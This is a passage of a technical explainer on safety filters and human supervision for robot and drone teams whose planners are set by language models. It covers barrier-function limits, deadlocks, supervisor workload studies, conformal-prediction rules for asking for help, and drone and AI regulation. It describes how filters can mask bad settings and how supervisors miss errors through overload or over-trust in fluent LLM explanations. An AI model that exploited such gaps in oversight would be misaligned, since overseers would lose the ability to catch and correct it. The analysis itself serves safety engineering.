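With γ = 1, the drone may fly at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre from the edge, and up to 0.1 metres per second at 10 centimetres. Under the bad weights, the planner's target is still 9.5 metres, but the filter slows the drone so it never crosses the edge. If the filter could adjust the speed continuously, any positive γ would work.

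A computer, however, sends a command and holds it until the next step. Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and a drone at 5 metres flies as fast as the filter allows:

| γ | Highest permitted speed | Position after 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m/s | 5.2 m |
| 5 | 5 m/s | 6.0 m |
| 10 | 10 m/s | 7.0 m |

With γ = 10, the filter itself allows the drone to fly a metre into the zone. At 7 metres, the condition forces the drone back out at 10 metres per second or more. If it returns to 5 metres and the planner keeps pushing it forwards, the cycle repeats. At the highest permitted speed, each step of length Δ*t* multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − γΔ*t*, so the drone stays out of the zone only if

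γ · Δ*t* ≤ 1.

With steps of 0.2 seconds, γ can be at most 5. An LLM asked for bolder flying might raise γ, just as it might raise a tracking weight, so engineers should fix or cap γ. The cap depends on the computer keeping to its schedule. If a step takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, a γ of 5 lets the drone fly from 5 metres to 7.5.

The example also assumes that the drone can change its speed instantly. A real drone may have too little room to brake, like the one that flew at a wall in the earlier example. The filter must therefore account for both speed and position, and Khan and colleagues use a version of the condition that does so.

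### Filters under a language model

SwarmGPT tested its filter on larger teams than the other systems did. The filter is an optimisation problem that each drone's program solves over a short horizon. Hard constraints keep the drone inside the flying area, limit its speed and thrust, and keep it clear of its neighbours and the air they push downwards. The drone must also reach the positions in the choreography on the beat. In simulation, the filter prevented collisions that the LLM's unfiltered shows would have caused. With 20 drones, it moved the drones by 8.49 centimetres on average when the LLM used ready-made movements, and by 23.02 centimetres when it wrote coordinates.

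The filter recalculates eight times a second. Its average solving time per drone rose from 2.9 milliseconds with 10 drones to 23.1 with 200. Schuck and colleagues also flew shows with up to 20 real drones, but they computed the filtered paths before take-off to avoid delays and ensure the filter found a solution. The flights show that real drones can follow these paths, but not whether the filter can respond to surprises in the air. The researchers warn that an infeasible plan may keep the filter from finding a solution, especially in a large swarm. The LLM's answers therefore still need checking before they reach the filter.

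In SAFER, the safety LLM also chooses which limits the filter enforces. It writes each limit in words, such as an instruction that a robot must stay away from users, and a program turns it into a barrier function. In a demonstration with two mobile robot arms, one arm drew back as a person approached, and the robots then finished their task. Khan and colleagues report no count of violations, and the 40 simulated tasks tested the plans rather than the barrier functions. The filter does not enforce a limit that the LLM leaves out, so engineers should permanently build in basic limits such as a minimum distance from people.

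Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, designed a filter for a car on a road whose grip is uncertain. (A different Wang led the work on the wheelchair.) An LLM turns the passenger's wishes into a limit on how far the car may stray from the centre line and a first estimate of the grip. As the car drives, a conventional program corrects that estimate from measurements. The filter then estimates *P*, the probability that the car will stay within the limit over a long period, and allows only commands for which

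(expected change in *P* per unit of time) ≥ −*a*(*P* − target), with *a* between 0 and 1.

Suppose the target is 0.9 and *P* is 0.96. With *a* = 0.5, the expected value of *P* may fall by 0.03 over the next time unit, to 0.93. With *a* = 2, it could fall by 0.12, to 0.84, which is below the target. The bound on *a* therefore serves the same purpose as the bound on γ. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected value of *P* never drops below the target if it starts above it and the car always satisfies the condition. The guarantee is about the average, so individual runs can still fail, and it depends on an accurate model of the car.

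In tests on simulated ice without an LLM, the filter kept the probability above the 90% target even when the planner looked only a short way ahead, while two rival controllers needed a longer horizon. The team then added three LLMs and measured the share of safe runs on an icy road:

| Passenger's instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive aggressively | 99% | 99% | 100% |
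| Then drive cautiously | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Wrongly assumes a dry road, first run | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Wrongly assumes a dry road, second run | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging the system, because a false description caused the crash of the merging car. Here, the LLMs initially relied on the passenger's mistaken description and set the grip at 0.82 to 0.90 on average, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements brought the estimate down to about 0.35 during the run. A false statement is less dangerous when a sensor can correct it, but many facts in a drone team's status report have no such sensor. The results also come from a single simulated car. The LLM sets the limit that the filter enforces, so if that limit were very loose, the filter would allow careless driving.

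### What a filter cannot do

A filter needs a hazard's location to keep a robot away from it. Khan and colleagues had the person wear a tracking helmet, and Schuck and colleagues located their drones with motion capture. A robot team outdoors has less accurate positions and may discover a jammer only when it loses radio contact. If the danger zone begins at 5 metres and the filter places the edge at 6, a drone can fly a metre into the zone without the filter intervening.

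Sometimes no safe command exists. Wang and colleagues report that a standard barrier condition had no solution in their icy-road problem, so they compared their filter with other methods. A drone between a wall and a spreading danger zone can also have no safe command, and engineers have to decide in advance which limit to relax.

Filters can also bring a team to a standstill. Suppose two drones face each other in a narrow corridor, one at 0 metres and the other at 4. Each must get to the other end, and they must stay 2 metres apart. If they approach at equal speeds, their filters slow them down until they hover at about 1 and 3 metres. They won't collide, but neither can reach its goal, and their batteries are running down. A separate program can detect the lack of progress and make one drone back out. Du and Chan cite work that uses LLMs to resolve such deadlocks. A slow model is better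 suited to resolving deadlocks than to avoiding collisions, because stopped robots can usually wait a few seconds.

A filter that works correctly can also hide a bad setting. With *w*₁ = *w*₃ = 10, the planner keeps pushing the drone forwards while the filter holds it at the edge of the zone, so the drone stays safe only as long as the filter works. Engineers can log how often and by how much the filter changes commands, and return to cautious weights when the corrections become large.

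Such a log doesn't show whether a mission is pointless. If the task LLM sends both drones to follow a parked car while the vehicles they should be tracking drive away, every command may be safe, in which case the filter doesn't intervene.

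## What can a human supervisor catch?

A person who saw both drones following a parked car would soon realise the mission had gone wrong. People can notice such a mistake without a written rule, and they sometimes know things that no sensor reports. But they need time to look and think, and they have little if an LLM changes the planner's settings every few seconds.

### Four roles for one person

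A human supervisor can comment, approve, answer or stop.

Commenting means making a remark that the LLM turns into new settings, as in the drone flights. *Human-Informed Adaptive Swarm Mission Planning in Dynamic Adversarial Environments* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to turn the supervisor's guidance into constraints, and a conventional solver then replans for only some of the robots. In simulations with previously unknown risk zones, this helped the team meet deadlines and stay safe. If such a constraint is hard, raising the tracking weight later cannot override the supervisor's comment.

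A supervisor who approves changes must accept each one before it takes effect. Answering questions is less work, because the robots carry on alone and the supervisor gets a question only when the LLM is uncertain. Stopping the team, by halting it or calling it home, requires the least understanding. But a drone that hovers inside a danger zone remains exposed, so a stop command should start a planned retreat.

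A supervisor cannot review every change before it takes effect, because the changes arrive too quickly. At the rates in Wu and colleagues' flights, the supervisor would face 12 new sets of weights and 3 new assignments a minute, or one decision every four seconds. Judging a set of weights takes longer than that, because the supervisor has to work out what the ratios mean for each drone near a zone. Most people would either fall behind or start accepting every change. Falling behind is also risky, because the old settings stay in force while a change waits for approval.

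It is more realistic to have the supervisor approve only the changes that matter. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe in *GURU* their company's system for engineering and operations, in which a person sets the goals, approves consequential actions and can always override the software. For the drones, a program could hold for approval any change that lowers the zone weight relative to the tracking weight or sends a drone through a known zone. If one change in ten met either condition, the supervisor would have 40 seconds to review each.

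### How many robots can one person watch?

In a series of US military field exercises, a single commander directed a swarm of about 100 ground and air robots through missions at urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two trained commanders at the last exercise, in November 2021. The system did not use an LLM. The commanders wore virtual-reality headsets and chose ready-made tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building. A program could then pick nearby robots with the right equipment. The team also prepared mission plans in advance and could test them in simulation.

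Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commanders often crossed the overload threshold, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and still completed their missions.

The low average is only partly reassuring. In a two-hour shift, 3.2% is almost four minutes of overload, during which the drone system's LLMs would make nearly 60 changes. Overload is most likely when a lot is going wrong, which is when the team most needs a supervisor. The study had only two commanders, both trained, so it shows that one person can direct 100 robots, but not that most people could.

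The limit looks much lower when a person has to keep track of each robot. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a headset that displayed a miniature 3D model of the site. Each pilot worked with 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions. The researchers paused every session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

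| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0–1) | Workload (1–10) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.17 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.83 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.33 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness fell most between 5 and 10 drones. With 15, they largely stopped improving the plan and reacted to alerts instead. One pilot said 5 would be comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator. The averages are imprecise because there were only six pilots. The drop in inspected points may also partly reflect a shortage of points to inspect, since 15 drones together covered about 482 of the 532.

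The two studies are compatible because the commanders directed groups, while the pilots had to account for individual drones. A supervisor who has to notice that one drone's camera has failed, and that the drone's settings no longer suit it, has a task more like the pilots'.

Team size can also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of coloured drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Workload tended to stay higher when the number of drones fell by two from one clip to the next than when the number did not change, and accuracy dropped when the number rose by eight or more.

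A supervisor may feel little immediate relief after losing a drone or two, and may miss things just after taking over a second team. Hunt and colleagues suggest using large changes in swarm size to reset a supervisor's workload, but a large increase would make the supervisor less accurate at the moment of the change. Watching clips differs from running a mission, where software could report a missing drone automatically.

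### People checking a language model's plans

In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested human approval of an LLM's plans. Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each worked through ten simulated disaster scenes with each of four set-ups, for a total of 400 trials. Three drones had to map the area, search for survivors and relay radio signals. In the full system, the LLM Qwen-14B-Chat proposed a plan, and the operator could accept it or say what was wrong.

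| Set-up | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code by hand | 87% | 1,295 s |
| LLM alone | 11% | 393 s |
| LLM with added knowledge and worked examples | 62% | 387 s |
| The same, with operator feedback | 94% | 463 s |

When an operator flagged a fault, replanning succeeded in 97% of cases. That figure excludes faults that nobody flagged, but the table allows a rough estimate of their number. Of every 100 missions, 38 failed without feedback and 6 failed with it. If the first plans were equally faulty in both set-ups, the operators must have flagged about 33 of the 38 bad plans and missed about 5. The true number may differ, because a needless correction can also ruin a good plan.

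Half of the failures without feedback came from wind zones that appeared at random places more than a minute into the mission, so nobody could have found them by reading the plan before take-off. In the paper's example, the operator receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest quadrant. People may therefore have done better partly because they had information that the LLM lacked. To separate the effect of information from that of judgement, the researchers would have to give the LLM the alert too.

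The workload results are unreliable. In the results table, workload is 28.3 out of 100 with feedback and 42.8 without, but according to the text, feedback raised it from 28.3 to 42.8. Both figures are well below the 71.2 for writing code by hand, but few supervisors would write code by hand in a real rescue.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines an LLM with formal rules that determine which task orders are allowed. The LLM breaks each task into steps, and a solver assigns the steps to robots. The supervisor can correct errors in the robots' perception, talk to the LLM about its plans, move tasks between robots and mark areas to explore.

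In a user study, 18 volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, planned missions by hand and with the system. The system cut the average number of interventions from 3.49 to 0.79, and non-experts needed 48 seconds to plan instead of 101. The paper's abstract claims a 49% drop in physiological stress, but that figure comes from a workload questionnaire. The paper reports an 11.2% reduction in stress based on the volunteers' heart rate and skin response.

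When the researchers removed human verification, the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4, and the score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9. This test is more informative about which faults people catch than the comparison with manual planning, which shows how much effort the system saves. The quality score measures how close a plan comes to an expert's, so it is biased towards plans that a knowledgeable person has corrected, but the number of completed tasks doesn't have this bias.

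Human verification also raised planning time from 2.5 to 15.2 seconds. At nearly 13 seconds per check, a supervisor would need more than three minutes to review one minute of the tracking drones' changes.

In Chen and colleagues' 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, one person performed 140 operations on the interface, or one every 4.7 seconds, although the paper describes the supervisor's involvement as sparse. Many of these operations were small, such as confirming that a detected object was a fire. In the trial with real robots, three people supervised eight robots, and each intervened about 16 times in ten minutes.

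*HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each robot its own LLM, which checks whether the robot can do the task that a central LLM has assigned to it. If the two LLMs give conflicting answers when tasks are reassigned, the system refers the decision to a person. In the simulated tests, that person could reply only once, with yes or no. The tests covered 50 household and workplace tasks, each repeated ten times.

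The full system succeeded in 92.4% of runs. Removing the person lowered the success rate to 88.2%, and removing the robots' own checks as well lowered it to 76.6%. The automatic checks added almost three times as much as the person did. The person was an expert who knew the simulator and always answered correctly, so a real supervisor would probably add less.

About 7.6% of runs still failed even though the person never made a mistake. A system that asks the person only when two LLMs give different answers cannot catch an error when both give the same wrong answer.

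### A rule for when to ask

Conformal prediction, which Du and Chan suggest for deciding when an LLM should defer, is a more principled way to choose when to ask questions. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to LLM planners in a system called KnowNo. The LLM proposes up to four next steps, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the LLM scores each option between 0 and 1.

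Suppose engineers have nine past cases, and the LLM gave the correct option these scores:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30, 0.10.

With an accepted error rate ε of 20%, the rule sets the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.30. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. If the LLM gives "drone A takes the target" 0.80 and "drone B takes it" 0.15, only the first option remains and the drones act on it. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.35, both options remain, so the drones ask the supervisor.

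The rule works because the new case resembles the old ones. If the engineers rank all ten cases by the score of the correct option, the new case is equally likely to be in any position. It falls below the threshold only if it is in one of the two lowest positions, which happens at most two times in ten. For *N* past cases, the threshold is the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th highest score. This works even if the LLM's scores are poor, but then more options survive and the robot asks more often.

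Ren and colleagues calibrated the rule on 400 cases, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single decisions and 4 hours for sequences. They then tested it on real robot arms:

| Test | Target | Correct plans without help | Correct plans with KnowNo | Tasks completed with KnowNo | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 41% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
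| Kitchen jobs, one step | 85% | 62% | 87% | 76% | 67% of jobs |

The plans met both targets, but only 76% of the kitchen jobs succeeded, because the guarantee does not cover the robot's movements. KnowNo also asked for help in 58% of them. At that rate, the tracking drones' 15 decisions a minute would produce about nine questions. A simpler threshold rule needed help in 81% of kitchen jobs to match KnowNo's plans. The LLM was PaLM-2L, which newer models have long replaced, and a better model should need less help. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of jobs.

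A mission with several decisions needs stricter calibration. If ten robots each make one decision with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. For a series of steps, Ren and colleagues score each past mission by its least confident correct step and set the threshold from those scores. The same calculation could treat a team's decisions as one series. The threshold then drops as the team grows, so more options pass it and the robots ask more questions. Wang, He and Kantaros (2025) have extended the method to robot teams.

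This scheme suits planner weights less well than task assignments. The LLM has to choose from a short list, so engineers would need to prepare a list of weight settings. Someone would also have to label the correct setting for each past case, which means deciding how much risk was acceptable in that case.

### When the hazard is new

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the engineers calibrated the rule in clear weather, and smoke now hides a target. The LLM might give the wrong assignment a score of 0.95 and the right one 0.03. Only the wrong one passes the threshold of 0.30, so the drones act on it without asking the supervisor, although this kind of case calls for human judgement. Grosvenor and colleagues warn more generally that estimates of uncertainty get worse under unfamiliar conditions.

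A system can fail often on rare hazards even if the calibration set includes them, because the promised success rate is an average. If a system is right 90% of the time in ordinary cases and 40% of the time in the one case in ten that involves an unusual hazard, its overall rate is 85%, which would meet KnowNo's kitchen target even though the system fails in most of the hazardous cases.

The proof also assumes that the text given to the LLM describes the objects correctly and that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers in their experiments, but a tired supervisor facing nine questions a minute would not always give them.

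A separate novelty alarm, like the one in the AESOP drone system, could cover part of this gap by sending unusual scenes to the supervisor regardless of the LLM's scores.

### Fluent explanations and vague remarks

A supervisor may accept a bad change because the LLM explains it well. Ji and colleagues show the operator a summary of the plan, the LLM's reasoning on request, and the code. They describe running only confirmed code as "completely mitigating the risk of LLM-introduced errors during execution". But 6% of missions failed with this safeguard, so confirmation cannot have removed every error.

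In Chen and colleagues' study, non-experts intervened 0.3 times on average and experts 1.1 times, and the experts' plans scored higher (9.8 versus 9.0). The researchers attribute the difference to the non-experts' unfamiliarity with the field. The non-experts may have trusted the system too much or not known what to change, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

Asking the LLM whether it is sure does not solve the problem. When Ren and colleagues compared this approach with KnowNo, its success rate was further from the target than KnowNo's.

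Rare faults make over-trust worse. If 1% of the tracking drones' changes are bad, a supervisor who accepts everything is still right 99 times out of 100. To measure over-trust, researchers could plant faulty assignments with convincing explanations and count how many the supervisors reject. None of the studies described here did this.

A better display would show consequences that conventional software has computed, such as "drone B will enter zone 3 in eight seconds". Grosvenor and colleagues likewise want reviewers to audit the record of checks and solver results rather than a language model's own account of what it did.

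A supervisor's ambiguous instruction can also cause a misunderstanding. Ren and colleagues deliberately used such instructions in their tests, including an order to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. For a drone team, "Keep away from that zone" is just as unclear if there are two zones. The robot can request clarification, but only if the LLM detects both possible meanings.

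A remark can also produce the wrong movement even when its meaning is clear to the LLM. For example, "Drive carefully" brought a robot closer to pedestrians. A supervisor could catch this kind of error more easily if the system restated the request as a distance in metres.

### When the supervisor loses contact

All four roles depend on a working connection, which field conditions often interrupt. The robots in Adams and colleagues' exercise needed a clear line of sight to a base station and periodically lost contact. Both *HMCF* and Chen and colleagues' system assume continuous communication, and both papers list this as a limitation. Chen and colleagues suggest that robots could meet at planned times and places to exchange data, which would suit a slow search better than a chase.

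The jamming that endangers a tracking drone also prevents the supervisor from sending it comments, answers or a stop command. Engineers can give each drone a permission that expires unless the supervisor's station keeps renewing it, so that a drone that loses contact switches to its retreat plan without a command. If the permission lasts ten seconds, a drone flying at 1 metre per second travels at most 10 metres between losing contact and making that switch.

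The retreat plan has to run entirely on the drone. In FleetScape's simulator, drones that the pilot isn't steering continue on their own, and hold their position or return home if a critical fault occurs. Holding position would be a poor choice inside a jammed area, so a tracking drone should fly out first, as it did under the planner that preceded the LLM system.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Part 107, the federal rules for small drones, allows a person to pilot only one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. A supervisor who acts as pilot for two tracking drones at once outdoors would therefore need a waiver, however capable the software is.

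The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Whether a robot team counts as high-risk depends on its use and on the product laws that cover it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

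The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse vehicles, to have a supervisory function where relevant. The supervisor must receive information from the machine remotely, including alerts about dangerous situations, and must be able to stop it or move it to a safe position.

Grosvenor and colleagues find a similar pattern in nuclear power, civil aviation and space, where guidance calls for an independent check on every consequential action and a person who can override the system. They note that these documents range from a proposed rule to research papers and do not form a single certification scheme. The US rule limits the number of aircraft per pilot, and the two EU laws require that a person can intervene, but none of the three limits how many decisions a minute the pilot or supervisor may face.
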